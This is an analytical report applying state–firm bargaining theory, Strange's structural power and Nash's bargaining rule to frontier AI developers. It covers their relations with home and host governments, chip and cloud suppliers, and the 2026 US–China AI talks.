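# Triangular diplomacy and state–firm bargaining theory applied to frontier AI developers

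## The question and the parties

State–firm bargaining theory is a branch of international political economy, the field that studies how governments and markets affect each other across borders. In this theory, a large company and a government are negotiators who each hold something the other wants. Scholars use it to try to explain who gets the better terms and why the terms shift over time. The broadest version is triangular diplomacy, a name the management scholar John Stopford and the political economist Susan Strange gave to three linked kinds of bargaining: between states, between states and firms, and between firms. Much of this work grew out of studies of oil companies, mines and factories in the second half of the twentieth century. It is an open question how well it fits a newer kind of firm, the frontier AI developer ("developer" for short), which trains AI models at or near the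 highest level of capability.

This report asks whose ends a frontier AI developer serves when it sells to a ministry in Berlin, builds a data centre in the Gulf or turns away a customer in Shanghai. Developers have long answered that they serve humanity as a whole. Anthropic, in its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the prospectus for its sale of shares to the public, describes its purpose as developing advanced AI "for the long-term benefit of humanity". Fried, in *Who Governs the Machine?*, argues that this answer no longer holds after the events of 2026. Governments now treat the most capable models as strategic assets, and a company that claims to speak for humanity still operates under one country's law. Davutoğlu, in *How AI is becoming a core instrument of state power*, takes a similar view of the United States, where the government has not nationalised any developers but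 draws them into its security work through procurement, early testing and control over chips. Davutoğlu adds that this does not amount to subordination.

By contrast, *Architecture Without an Architect?* (2026), a study of global AI governance, emphasizes that although states can regulate markets and control key inputs, private firms still decide what to build, how fast, with which safeguards and when to release it. Both descriptions seem accurate. In *The Silicon Sovereignty Paradox*, Singh and Reuel (2025) account for both by sorting events by who affected whom. A state can strengthen or weaken an AI firm, or a firm can do the same to a state, and they give an example of each. Their scheme classifies what happened, while bargaining theory is meant to explain why one party gave way.

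### The developers and their home states

A firm's home state is the state where it has its headquarters and main legal seat. Any other state where it sells, builds or employs people is a host state. Anthropic's home state is clearly the United States, because it is a Delaware corporation with its head office in San Francisco and it chose the Nasdaq exchange for its shares. Britain and Japan, where it has offices, are host states.

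The other main American developers are OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT; Google; Meta; and xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, now part of SpaceX. Google's AI subsidiary, Google DeepMind, is based in London, which makes Britain an unusually important host. In *Why China's AI bench is harder to beat than any single lab*, Gul (2026) also counts Amazon and Nvidia among American model makers, but describes the frontier as largely a contest among Anthropic, OpenAI and Google.

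China has a longer list of developers. DeepSeek grew out of a hedge fund, and Z.ai, also known as Zhipu, grew out of Tsinghua University. Moonshot AI makes the Kimi models, and Alibaba, ByteDance, Tencent, Baidu, Huawei and MiniMax have their own model families. In June 2026 Meituan, a food-delivery company, released a strong model trained without Nvidia hardware. *Red Lines* (2026), from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, put the number of Chinese developers with formidable systems at seven or more. Europe is well behind, and its best-known developer is France's Mistral. Segal's *The AI Balance of Power* counts forty notable models from the United States in 2024, fifteen from China and three from Europe.

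These numbers affect bargaining. Gul argues that China would stay at the frontier even if one or two of its companies failed. Having more companies also gives Beijing other suppliers when one disappoints it, whereas Washington has perhaps three companies at the very front and would be hurt by losing any of them. It is less clear how much this scarcity helps an American developer in practice, because rivals can take over a government contract it loses.

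### What each side wants from the other

Chhabra (2025) told the US Senate's foreign relations committee that the American lead depends on energy, talent and, above all, "compute", meaning large collections of AI chips. Governments can restrict developers' access to all three. The US government controls exports of the most advanced chips, which affects Chinese developers most. According to CNAS (2026), they build their models partly by smuggling in US-designed chips and using data centres in other countries to get around the controls.

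Electricity comes through grids that states run or regulate. Singh and Reuel cite a forecast that data centres worldwide will use around 945 terawatt-hours by 2030, more than twice the level when the forecast was made. They also point out that a government could restrain a developer just by threatening its connection to the grid. Data centres also need land and building permits, and sometimes permission to run gas turbines on site.

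Developers also need foreign customers. Axios' *Anthropic export ban sounds alarms for AI industry* (2026) tied the valuations of Anthropic and OpenAI to worldwide adoption of their most advanced models. Chinese developers need foreign buyers even more urgently. Huxiu's *DeepSeek、智谱与Kimi，竞争前沿生存空间* (2026), an article in the Chinese business press, put the combined annualised revenue of DeepSeek, Z.ai and Moonshot at about $2 billion, compared with more than $100 billion for OpenAI and Anthropic, and treated overseas markets as the Chinese companies' most likely way to earn more.

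Developers also want legal protection, both for what they do (training on copyrighted text, for instance) and against people who would copy or steal their models. Zhou (2026), in *The China Clause*, reviews the risks that Anthropic listed for investors, including state-sponsored theft and rivals who reconstruct a model's abilities by sending it large numbers of queries. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) quotes policy submissions in which Anthropic and OpenAI asked the US government for a security partnership, including classified intelligence on threats. Developers offered voluntary cooperation and wanted lighter regulation in return.

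Governments cannot easily build these systems themselves. Segal compares roughly $3.3 billion of US federal spending on non-defence AI research in fiscal 2025 with more than $109 billion of private American investment in AI in 2024. So the US military buys what it needs, and *Demonstrating Restraint* (2026) cites awards to Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI with a ceiling of $200 million. Governments also want information from developers. Segal notes that developers understand their own systems better than regulators do, and that a government without their help may miss a sudden jump in capability or a weakness shared by many systems.

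Host states mostly look for investment and for access they can rely on. *The Commodification of AI Sovereignty* (2026) compares current deals for "sovereign AI", in which a country acquires computing capacity on its own soil, with earlier fights over oil. The company brings the infrastructure and the country opens up its land and resources. Leicht, in *Can You Poach A Frontier Lab?*, sees three gains for a country that hosts a developer's data centres:

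- It can threaten to switch off capacity that the world market would miss.
- It can hold the developer to its supply contracts, because a developer that stops serving the country loses the use of the machines there.
- It can tax some of the income that moves from workers' wages to AI companies.

### Which assets can move

Developers sometimes hint that bad policy will drive them abroad. The credibility of such a warning depends on what they could take with them.

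A developer trains a model by processing huge quantities of text and other data on thousands of chips, often for months. Training adjusts the model's internal numbers, called weights, until the model performs well. Anyone who has the weights and enough chips can run the model. The largest Kimi model has about three trillion weights, according to Huxiu. At one or two bytes each, they take up three to six terabytes, which fits on a single large hard drive.

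Most leading American models are available only by remote access. A customer in Warsaw sends a request over the internet, a data centre runs the model and returns the answer, and the weights stay under the developer's control. The developer can start such a service in a new country within days and end it in minutes. Many Chinese developers publish their weights instead. They win users quickly this way, but they cannot later cut anyone off, because nobody can recall the copies.

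Data centres tie a developer down. jhallard, in *Can You Nationalize a Frontier AI Lab?*, likens the leading developers to heavy industry because of the land, buildings, turbines and grid capacity at their disposal. According to Leicht, Anthropic alone had around a million of Amazon's Trainium2 chips coming online through a single 2.2-gigawatt American project, while all of EuroHPC, the European public supercomputing programme, had roughly 57,000 comparable chips. Contracts also tie a developer down, even where someone else owns the building. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, puts Anthropic's commitments to pay for computing power at roughly $800 billion.

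Redwood Research's *Frontier AI companies probably can't leave the US* argues that to escape American leverage, a company would have to move its chips, staff, money and intellectual property, including model weights. Taking controlled chips out of the country counts as an export even if nobody sells them, and the president can tighten the export rules without Congress. Under a separate emergency law, the president can freeze assets and block transactions with foreigners after finding an unusual threat from abroad. Secrecy would not help much, because smugglers typically move a few thousand chips at a time and a developer would need to move millions. Individual researchers could still leave with what they remember, but Redwood Research doubts this would be enough to compete with the companies that stayed.

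A reader commenting on the forum version of *Frontier AI companies probably can't leave the US* objected that data centres are already being built in the Middle East and that the president has made a special effort to allow chip sales to China. The author accepted this as weak evidence of a more permissive government, but replied that chip sales leave the profits with American firms, while a developer's departure would not. That reply seems right, but no leading American developer has tried to leave, so the argument rests on legal powers and a guess about political will. It also covers only a complete exit. A company that cannot move its existing data centres abroad can still choose where to build the next one, and several governments can compete for it until construction starts.

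### Partner, instrument and multi-state bargainer

Whose goals a developer serves depends a good deal on what would happen if it refused. Three roles cover most cases. The examples are invented.

A *partner* is a firm that trades with its home government on terms either side can refuse without serious harm. For example, a developer could let government scientists test its next model for a month in exchange for briefings on foreign hackers, where both sides could manage without the exchange.

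A firm is an *instrument* if its home government can direct how it treats third parties, even against the firm's wishes, because refusing would hurt the firm more than complying. For example, a developer is an instrument if it closes the accounts of paying customers in a friendly country because its government will otherwise stop its supply of chips.

A *multi-state bargainer* is a firm that uses a credible offer from one state to get better terms from another. For example, a developer with a signed offer of cheap hydropower from one government shows it to a neighboring government and gets a larger tax break.

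"Instrument" has a narrower meaning here than in Davutoğlu's title, where it refers to AI as a technology. A government may rely heavily on a developer's models and still be unable to force the developer to do anything.

A developer's role depends on the bargain, so one developer can hold all three roles at once. It can be a partner on security testing, an instrument on exports, and a multi-state bargainer over where to build a data centre. Even a single government department can treat a developer inconsistently. Segal points out that the Pentagon labelled Anthropic a supply-chain risk while American forces were using its Claude model to support operations in Iran.

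The roles also do not describe the parties' motives. Leicht mentions the "export control hawks at Anthropic", people who favour strict limits on the sale of AI technology to China. If a developer with such views turns away a Chinese customer, it may be doing what it would have done without any order from Washington. An outsider can tell agreement from obedience only when the firm and its government want different things, so the open quarrels of 2026 are better evidence than the quieter years of cooperation before them.

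### Why the older theories need adapting

The classic studies were about Western companies that invested in mines or oilfields in developing countries. The danger came from the host government, which could raise taxes or seize the site once the company had spent its money and could not get it back out. The economist Raymond Vernon called this shift in bargaining power the obsolescing bargain. The home government more often protected the company than opposed it.

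AI developers now often face the strongest pressure from their home governments. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction*, recounts that President Trump told all federal agencies in February 2026 to stop using Anthropic's technology after the company refused to let the military use its models for all lawful purposes. In June, the Commerce Department's export order led Anthropic to suspend two models for all customers worldwide. The company has since warned investors that its position on AI safety could bring "political backlash, or disproportionate regulatory action", as Stanciuc (2026) quotes from the prospectus in *Anthropic IPO filing warns of 'political backlash' over AI safety*. The Chinese government is in an even stronger position over its own firms. Segal grants that the interests of Chinese technology firms and the state do not always coincide, but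 sees little question that the Communist Party is in command.

The theory therefore has to treat the home state as a bargaining opponent. Much of what an American developer cannot move is in the United States, as are its investors and the legal powers over chips. Host governments used to worry about what the foreign company would do to them, and now they also have to worry about what its home government will make it do. Froman, in *The AI Sovereignty Paradox at Home and Abroad*, saw disputes over sovereignty and AI coming to a head in Washington and New Delhi at about the same time. The old pattern partly survives abroad. When an American developer negotiates over a new data centre in a country that wants the investment, the parties are much the same as in Vernon's day, and the asset is similarly hard to move once it is built.

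## Triangular diplomacy and structural power

By the late 1980s, governments that had once distrusted multinational companies were competing to attract them. To explain the change, Stopford and Strange argued in *Rival States, Rival Firms* (1991) that diplomacy between states had become only one side of a triangle.

### Why governments bargain with firms

In the opening chapter, *The New Diplomacy*, Stopford and Strange put forward six general propositions. The first is that states now compete less for territory than for the means to create wealth on the territory they already have. They argue that governments, which used to seek power to become rich, now seek wealth to gain power, mostly the power to keep order at home rather than to conquer other states. If so, industrial policy should start to outweigh foreign and defence policy when a country allocates its resources.

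In *States, Firms and Diplomacy*, Strange (1992) asked her colleagues in international relations to study firms as actors in world politics. She attributed the rise of firms to rapid technological change, capital that crossed borders more easily, and cheap transport and communication. Middlebury's *Strange*, a course summary of the article, explains that a firm could now choose where to produce, so a state that wanted the factory had to persuade the firm.

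Technology also matters because products with a short life push their makers to look for wider markets, as Gwynn notes in *Trade as a Secondary Structure*, a commentary on Strange. A firm has to earn back its development costs before the product goes out of date, and customers at home may be too few. This fits frontier AI developers closely, since a model can be very expensive to train and fall behind its competitors within months.

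In a chapter on the dilemmas governments face, Stopford and Strange describe how mobile capital and know-how conflict with immobile labour. A government cannot send its national workforce to where investors are, so it has to attract investors to the country. Firms also make deals with one another over technology, supplies and markets, and these deals help determine which countries get the work.

The argument assumes that the firm can invest elsewhere and that the government values the investment more than what it gives up to attract it. Neither condition holds everywhere. In *Global Competition*, the book's third chapter, Stopford and Strange stress how unevenly change had affected different industries. Electronics had transformed many but left farming much as it was. If car prices had fallen as fast as computer memory prices over the previous twenty years, a Rolls-Royce would have cost 50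 cents. Bargaining power should vary just as much, which is a reason to check conclusions about car factories before applying them to AI.

### What the country studies found

Stopford and Strange tested these ideas on more than 50 multinationals and 100 investment projects in Brazil, Malaysia and Kenya. They arranged the results in a "matrix of agendas", which showed how many different factors affected the bargaining over each project.

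The three countries' economies differed widely. According to the book's *Appendix* (1991), Brazil's national product in 1988 was about $323 billion, Malaysia's $35 billion and Kenya's barely $8 billion. Average income was similar in Brazil and Malaysia, at around $2,000 a head, and far lower in Kenya. Malaysia saved the largest share of its income, and its exports, 45 percent of which were manufactures, grew fastest during the 1980s. The *Appendix* uses these figures to warn against treating "developing country" as a meaningful category.

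In their final chapter, *The Way Forward*, Stopford and Strange describe host governments as caught between two millstones. The upper one is structural change, which forces them to compete for shares of world markets. The lower one is their dependence on both foreign investors and political supporters at home, who often want opposite things. Foreign investors face the same pressure from above and, from below, governments that resist more accommodating policies. Stopford and Strange found few other generalisations that held up when they looked closely at particular cases, and advice that suited Brazil could be quite wrong for Kenya.

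This result is useful, though modest for a book with such a broad thesis. The terms a country got depended on its resources, social structure and political history, as well as on how badly it wanted the factory. All three countries studied were hosts, so the research was not designed to show what happens when a firm's own government turns against it.

### Relational and structural power

The book's theory of power comes from Strange's earlier *States and Markets* (1988), which distinguishes relational power from structural power. Relational power is the power of A to get B to do something B would not otherwise do. Germany had it over Sweden in 1940, when it made the neutral country let German troops cross its territory. Structural power is the power to shape the arrangements within which other states, companies and people have to operate.

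Her examples of structural power involve ordinary trade and insurance. The United States shaped how the world trades wheat and maize, including the use of futures contracts to hedge against price changes, and even the Soviet Union accepted this system when it bought grain. Anyone insuring a very large risk has to accept how Lloyd's of London spreads such risks among insurers. Nobody had to threaten the Soviet Union or shipowners, because they wanted grain or insurance and these were the established ways to get them.

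Both relational and structural power appear in AI. The US Commerce Department exercised relational power in June 2026, when its order led Anthropic to suspend two models, which the company would not have chosen to do. American control over advanced chips is a form of structural power. A developer in Hangzhou that designs its next model to need fewer chips is adjusting to American rules, even if no American official has heard of the company.

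Strange identifies four sources of structural power: control over security, over production, over credit, and over knowledge, beliefs and ideas. She pictures them as the four faces of a glass pyramid. Each face supports the other three, and none is always the most important. She disagrees with Marxist writers and the political economist Robert Cox, who treat production as the foundation of the other three.

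Structural power is hard to demonstrate because it often leaves no evidence, whereas relational power can be seen when one party asks and the other gives way. This makes it easy to attribute structural power to whoever benefited from an arrangement. Examining each of Strange's four sources separately at least makes an unsupported claim harder to sustain.

### Which sources developers hold

States still hold most of the power over security. Strange argues that anyone who protects people from violence can also get their way on other matters, and that people will give up more for protection as they feel more threatened. Developers need this protection themselves, since they want help against state-sponsored theft of their models. They sell useful tools to armed forces, but this doesn't let them decide whom those forces protect. Segal raises the possibility that developers with superintelligent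 systems could launch cyberattacks or build new weapons. That would overturn the state's advantage, but only if the technology becomes capable enough and the state fails to get hold of it first.

To Strange, power over production means deciding what to make, who makes it and by what means. AI developers have only part of this power. They decide what to build and when to release it, but others control most of the chips and electricity they need. A developer can change its plans for a model quickly but may wait years for a power connection.

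In Strange's view, people underrated credit. She argues that large investments in a modern economy are financed by credit rather than last year's profits, and that lenders can create credit as long as they have confidence in the borrower. Frontier AI is an extreme case. Anthropic's commitments to pay for computing power are several times the annual revenue of the whole industry, so they make sense only if suppliers and investors believe revenue will be much higher later. This dependence on expected revenue gives suppliers and investors a good deal of power over developers. It also lets governments hurt a developer without directly restricting its funds, because an order that closes foreign markets undermines the forecasts its financing depends on.

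Developers' structural power is greatest in knowledge. Strange attributes this power to people who can limit access to what they know, and says much of it may lie beyond the reach of any state. Singh and Reuel cite GPT-4, whose size, hardware, training data and training method OpenAI declined to disclose. Segal points out that developers could also cut weaker states off from models or computing power in a dispute over taxes or content moderation. Developers that publish their models' weights give up the option of cutting off access to those models.

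A government with enough power over a developer can use even the developer's power over knowledge, as the June 2026 order illustrates. Anthropic could suspend the models everywhere because it controlled access to them, and that control made the company a useful target for the order.

To a host state, the American government and American developers can look like a single bloc. Strange took a similar view in 1988, when she rejected the common view that American power was in decline and wrote that "the United States government and the corporations dependent upon it" had kept their structural power. *Structural Power, Power*, an online guide to her writings, summarises a 1993 article in which she gives firms more weight, treating them, rather than their dealings with states, as the more important source of structural change. The events of 2026 fit neither position well, because Washington and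 Anthropic were plainly not one actor and Anthropic was not setting the terms.

### States with states: the talks of 2026

Xi Jinping visited Washington for three days in late September 2026. The Business Times' *'Under human control'* (2026) reports that Xi urged safeguards on AI while President Trump resisted curbs. According to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*, the two governments agreed to set up a channel for handling AI-related incidents and to speed up work on military crisis communications. They also agreed to continue a Board of Trade that had started work that week. The White House said the leaders preferred the term "super intelligence" to "artificial intelligence". The visit produced no major breakthroughs, but analysts thought the new working groups might keep disputes from escalating.

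The leaders met again on 19 November in Shenzhen, during a summit of Asia-Pacific economies. EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026) describes much the same split, with Trump opposing global regulation and Xi favouring coordination on safety. BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) reports that they did agree on "minimum guardrails". The next day Scott Bessent, the US treasury secretary, told CNBC the two had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans* (2026). Udinmwen's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (2026) notes that neither side has explained how this will work.

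AI was only one item in these negotiations. BigGo Finance also lists about $60 billion in tariff reductions, more Chinese purchases of American farm goods and an extension of the trade truce due to expire in January. When governments bargain over several issues at once, they can trade a concession on chips for one on soybeans, so a developer's market may change for reasons unrelated to AI.

Strange would probably have looked at what the leaders left out. In *States and Markets* she counts the ability to keep an issue off the agenda as an important form of power. Trump's opposition to global rules kept them off the agenda in Shenzhen. American developers did not have to defeat a treaty on frontier models because their government would not discuss one, though they may not all have wanted this help.

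The governments will need firms to carry out what they agreed. Two presidents can promise that a human will approve a strike, but engineers have to build the system so that the human has the time and information to say no. An incident channel is little use unless somebody reports incidents to the government, and the developer will often be the first to know about them.

### Firms with firms: cloud and chip suppliers

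Frontier AI developers may bargain most often with other firms, the third side of Stopford and Strange's triangle. This side is easy to neglect because a supply contract does not look like diplomacy. Developers need more computing power than almost any of them can build alone, and the companies that sell it are often their shareholders, competitors or both.

Microsoft invested $1 billion in OpenAI in 2019 and became its exclusive cloud provider, while OpenAI's models gave Microsoft a lead over other software companies. In January 2025 Microsoft gave up exclusivity and accepted a right of first refusal on new capacity. It gave up that right in October 2025, and in return kept a stake of about 27 percent in the restructured OpenAI, which also promised to buy another $250 billion of Microsoft's cloud services. Each company had something the other would have struggled to replace, and the terms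 moved in OpenAI's favour as it found other cloud suppliers.

Anthropic spread its dependence across several suppliers earlier. Amazon had invested $8 billion in it by the end of 2024 and supplied its Trainium chips. Google, also an investor, agreed in October 2025 to provide up to a million of its AI chips. A month later Microsoft and Nvidia promised to invest up to $15 billion between them, and Anthropic committed to buying $30 billion of computing power from Microsoft. Running the same models on three kinds of chips takes extra engineering work, but it means no single supplier can stop the company.

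A supplier in this position has mixed motives. If Google cut Anthropic off, it would lose a large customer and reduce the value of its shares in the company, but its Gemini models would have one fewer competitor. Amazon and Nvidia also make their own models. In ordinary times, the revenue is probably worth more to these suppliers than the damage to a rival. Their choice is harder to predict in a severe chip shortage, when every chip they sell is one they cannot use to train their own next model.

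Chinese developers also depend on companies that compete with them. Huawei makes AI chips as well as models. Alibaba runs a cloud business and has invested in Moonshot, which competes with Alibaba's own models. American export controls increase this dependence, since a Chinese developer that cannot count on Nvidia has fewer chip suppliers to choose from.

### How a move on one side changes another

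The theory's most useful claim is that the three sides are connected. The chip controls are a good example. BigGo Finance reports that Washington tightened its limits on exports of advanced AI chips to China shortly before the Shenzhen meeting. This is a move by one state against another, but it also takes customers away from American chip companies and sends Chinese developers to domestic suppliers, which can then ask for more. Beijing also gains influence over its developers, because it can help decide who gets scarce domestic chips.

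Some evidence supports this chain. Meituan trained its strong June 2026 model without Nvidia hardware, so at least one Chinese company has managed the switch. However, smuggled chips and rented data centres abroad weaken the effect, because a developer that can still get American chips needs Huawei and Beijing's goodwill less.

State pressure on a firm can also affect its competition with other firms. Trump's February 2026 ban on Anthropic's technology in federal agencies improved the position of its rivals, because the agencies still needed AI models. Suppliers can also be involved in state action against a firm. According to press reports, Amazon, a supplier to Anthropic and an investor in it, played a part in the June order against the company.

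Stargate, a plan to build data centres across the United States, began as an agreement between firms. Singh and Reuel describe how OpenAI, the Japanese investor SoftBank, the software company Oracle and the investment company MGX announced it in January 2025, with up to $500 billion to be spent by 2029. Trump called it the largest AI infrastructure project in history. The announcement gave the new president something to celebrate and made OpenAI harder for Washington to ignore. Because MGX is one of Abu Dhabi's state-backed investors, the project also brought in a foreign state's money. This blurs the boundaries of the triangle, since it is unclear whether a state-backed fund that buys a share of a project is bargaining as a firm or as a government.

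### How well the triangle has aged

Stopford (2005) returned to the model fourteen years later in *Revisiting Rival States: Beyond the Triangle?*. He recalls the "seemingly benign conditions" in which he and Strange had worked. States were offering firms generous incentives, opinion had shifted towards seeing multinationals as good for development, and fears about corruption and meddling in domestic politics had faded. Under those conditions, he writes, it made sense to look at all three sides of the triangle to understand what made countries and firms competitive.

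Only some of these conditions hold for frontier AI. Governments still court developers with land, electricity and quick permits, but the trust has mostly gone. The US government has called one of the country's leading developers a supply-chain risk, and host governments worry about losing access to American models. If triangular diplomacy depends on the kind of goodwill that existed in the late 1980s, it should work badly now.

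Bargaining does not seem to require the parties to like each other, and hostility arguably makes the links between the sides easier to see. The theory's premise that states care more about wealth than about rivalry with other states is more doubtful. CERRE's *AI Governance and Geopolitics* (2026), from a Brussels think tank, finds that US federal policy has moved from a market-driven approach towards state influence over the whole chain of AI technology, mainly to win a geopolitical race with China. With its chip controls, the US gives up sales for the sake of security. Stopford and Strange expected almost the reverse, that industrial policy would start to override defence policy.

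One could reply that competition for wealth and competition for military power have merged. In *The Big AI State*, Chen (2026) treats the Trump administration's looser permitting rules and its attempts to block state AI laws as part of an industrial policy aimed at global technological dominance. On this reading, governments still compete for the means to create wealth, but they now think the same technology will determine which of them is militarily stronger. This preserves part of the premise, but it also means a government may reject a profitable bargain because the other side would profit too, which the 1991 version of the theory does not easily explain.

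Gwynn also mentions the common criticism that Strange disregarded international regimes, the shared rules and organisations through which states cooperate. The European Union's AI law suggests why this criticism matters. A developer that wants European customers faces rules that 27 states made together, and cannot simply play one state against another.

### Singh and Reuel's matrix

Singh and Reuel begin by objecting that recent writing on technology companies treats relations between states and AI firms as a fight that one side must lose. Their four-box matrix lists political, economic and technical means for each direction of influence, along with a case.

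| Direction | Case | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| A firm weakens a state | Meta in the United States and Russia | Foreign influence campaigns used its platforms to reach American voters. Its platforms also carried dissent in Russia until the government banned them in 2022. |
| A state weakens firms | The European Union's digital and AI laws | Large platforms must accept audits and explain their decisions, with fines of up to 6 percent of annual turnover. |
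| A firm strengthens a state | DeepSeek in China | Its models follow censorship rules and run in government services and surveillance systems. |
| A state strengthens firms | The United States under Trump's second term | The government withdrew safety rules and backed the Stargate project. |

The idea that states and firms can strengthen each other is older than Singh and Reuel suggest. Mutual dependence was the declared subject of *Rival States, Rival Firms*. The matrix adds detail about means, particularly technical ones. A government can hold back a firm by demanding safety tests, and a firm can hold back a regulator by disclosing nothing about how its model works. Strange's broad category of knowledge does not separate these two means.

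The matrix is also narrower than the triangle because it covers only the state–firm side. It classifies Stargate as a government helping firms, which leaves out Abu Dhabi's interest and the bargain between OpenAI and its partners. It classifies DeepSeek as a firm helping its state, but the American chip controls that shaped DeepSeek's work are part of the contest between two states. A single event can also fall into several boxes. For example, the June 2026 order weakened Anthropic, showed how much Washington could do, and probably helped Anthropic's competitors.

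Singh and Reuel acknowledge that they have no measure of how much power anyone gained or lost, and that they cannot always tell whether a firm meant to weaken a state. Uncertainty about intent is a serious problem in the Meta case, where outsiders ran the campaigns and the company mainly provided the means. They also leave out countermeasures. A government that relies on a firm's surveillance tools may look stronger at first and later find that it cannot govern without the firm. The triangle handles such sequences better because it rests on the expectation that each bargain will change the next one.

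### Does the triangle predict anything?

A sceptic could say that the triangular model labels events without explaining them, because any event in AI politics involves states, firms or both and so fits somewhere on the triangle.

Strange's own standards strengthen the objection. In *States and Markets* she denies that renaming known facts or sorting them into new categories amounts to theory. She says a theory has to give causes and solve a puzzle that common sense does not. She does not think it has to predict, because human behaviour has too many irrational elements for confident forecasts, and she calls the record of economists who try "abysmal". She could therefore dismiss the demand for predictions, but not the charge that the triangle is only a set of categories.

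The triangular model avoids that criticism because it includes a mechanism. Firms have more influence over governments when they can take their investment elsewhere. This explains why governments, which can tax and use force, negotiate with companies at all. It also produces testable predictions, regardless of Strange's views on forecasting. A developer with several chip suppliers should get better terms than a developer with one. Tighter American chip controls should make Chinese developers more dependent on domestic suppliers and on Beijing. If the controls tightened for years without changing Chinese developers' relations with either, that would be strong evidence against the claim that the sides of the triangle are connected.

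Researchers have done little of this testing. Babic, Fichtner and Heemskerk (2017) found in *States versus Corporations* that scholars had mostly ignored Strange's call to bring firms into the study of world politics, or had answered it with unsatisfactory evidence and methods. The country studies of 1991 cannot make up for this, because they mainly showed how much outcomes differ from place to place.

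The theory is also weakest when the sides have conflicting interests, which is when people most want an answer. Suppose Washington considers letting Nvidia sell better chips to China. Nvidia would gain revenue, Chinese developers would gain computing power, American developers would face stronger competitors, and the president could trade approval of the sale for a concession on tariffs. The triangle helps to list these effects but not to weigh them. Predicting whether the sale will go ahead also requires knowing what each party would lose by walking away.

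## Bargaining power and outside options

A party's outside option is what it gets if the negotiation fails and it takes its best alternative. A developer that can sell to banks in Tokyo has a decent outside option when it negotiates with the Pentagon. A ministry negotiating with a developer also has one if it can buy a similar model from a competitor. Bargaining theorists treat these alternatives as a main source of power, because a party that would do well without a deal has little reason to accept a bad one.

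### Goals, resources and constraints

By the early 2000s, many scholars of international business had abandoned the bargaining theory of the 1970s because governments had mostly stopped screening foreign investors. In *From the Obsolescing Bargain to the Political Bargaining Model*, Eden, Lenway and Schuler tried to revive it by dropping the assumption that the main bargain happens when a firm enters a country. In their political bargaining model, firms and governments negotiate repeatedly over all kinds of policy, and the outcomes depend on each side's goals, resources and constraints.

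The two sides' goals may agree, differ or conflict, but a deal is possible as long as each side can advance its own goals by cooperating. Firms want profit, but they also want legitimacy, meaning that the country accepts them as insiders. How much each side has at stake also matters. A month of safety testing may be the main business of a small government institute and only a minor delay for a developer, but it may matter more to the developer if a competitor is about to release a better model.

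Eden and colleagues divide a firm's resources by what protects them from imitation. The law protects patents and exclusive contracts. Tacit resources, such as routines that people learn by doing, are protected because they are hard to explain or transfer. Relational resources are ties to suppliers, customers and officials. AI developers have all three kinds, and the tacit kind may be the hardest for a government to take, since researchers who know why a training run failed can resign. A government's main resources are tied to its territory, such as its market, land and electricity.

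Potential bargaining power is the ability to withhold something the other side values. That value depends on how badly the other side needs the resource and what alternatives it has, not on what the owner thinks it is worth. A model that cost billions to train gives its developer no bargaining power over a ministry that is satisfied with a free one. Spare grid capacity that a government barely notices may be very valuable to a developer whose chips are sitting unused for lack of electricity.

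Constraints can make a party's actual power smaller than its potential power, and the ability to coerce the other side can make it larger. Earlier contracts are one such constraint on AI developers. Rijo (2026), in *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute*, reports that Anthropic had committed to buying $895.4 billion of computing power, against revenue of $17.0 billion in the third quarter of 2026. At that pace, the commitments equal about thirteen years of revenue. A company with such obligations cannot comfortably give up sales for long to hold out for better terms. Courts also constrain governments, though not always reliably. Nolan recounts that a district court largely sided with Anthropic in August against the Pentagon's supply-chain designation, but a divided appeals panel upheld the designation in September.

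Eden and colleagues also cite a study of Canada's National Energy Program, which foreign oil companies defeated by moving their rigs abroad, cancelling new investments and getting the US government to take their side. An American AI developer in a dispute with Washington is in a weaker position, because it cannot easily move its data centres and the government that would usually support it is its opponent.

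The political bargaining model is more useful for identifying the factors that matter than for weighing them. If resources favour the developer and constraints favour the government, the model can't be used to predict which will do better.

### Nash's rule

In 1950, the mathematician John Nash proposed a rule for how two parties would divide the gains from a deal. *Integrating host-country political heterogeneity into MNE-state bargaining* (Bhaumik, Estrin and Narula, 2024) applies this rule to multinational enterprises (MNEs) and host governments.

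In the simplest case, a firm earns a profit P in the host country, receives a subsidy S and pays tax at a rate t. The firm ends up with S + (1 − t)P and the government with tP − S. If the profit is 100, the subsidy 10 and the tax rate 30 percent, the firm gets 80 and the government 20. The two amounts add up to P, so the tax and the subsidy only determine how the firm and the government split the profit.

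If the talks fail, each side falls back on its outside option. The firm can invest in the next-best country, and the government can offer the site and the subsidy to another investor. Let X1 and X2 be what the firm and the government get from a deal, and D1 and D2 their outside options. Under Nash's rule, they choose the split that maximises

(X1 − D1)(X2 − D2)

Each bracket is what one side gains compared with walking away. If the parties can transfer value one for one, the product is largest when these gains are equal, so each side gets the value of its outside option plus half of what is left. The equal division follows from Nash's assumption that parties in identical positions should get identical results, not from observation of real negotiations.

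Bhaumik and colleagues write about host governments, which usually have little control over the firm's alternatives. Kenya, for example, cannot stop a manufacturer from building its factory in Malaysia. A home government can sometimes block a firm's alternatives because its export laws apply to the firm's products in every foreign market, and this changes the results considerably.

### Dividing 100 units

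Suppose a developer and its home government could create 100 units of value (an invented figure) by working together. The government would clear the developer's staff for secret work, and the developer would adapt its model.

| Situation | Developer's outside option | Government's outside option | Left to share | Developer gets | Government gets |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both have good alternatives | 40 | 20 | 40 | 60 | 40 |
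| The government can close foreign markets | 10 | 20 | 70 | 45 | 55 |
| The government also comes to depend on the model | 10 | 0 | 90 | 55 | 45 |

At first the outside options add up to 60, which leaves 40 units to share. Each side gets its outside option plus 20 units, so the developer gets 60 and the government 40. The product of their gains is 20 × 20 = 400, compared with 25 × 15 = 375 for a split of 65 to 35.

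Then the government gains the power to close the developer's foreign markets. Without a deal, the developer would now get only 10. That leaves 70 units to share, and the split becomes 45 for the developer and 55 for the government. The developer has lost 15 units even though every foreign market is still open, because the threat is enough if the developer believes it.

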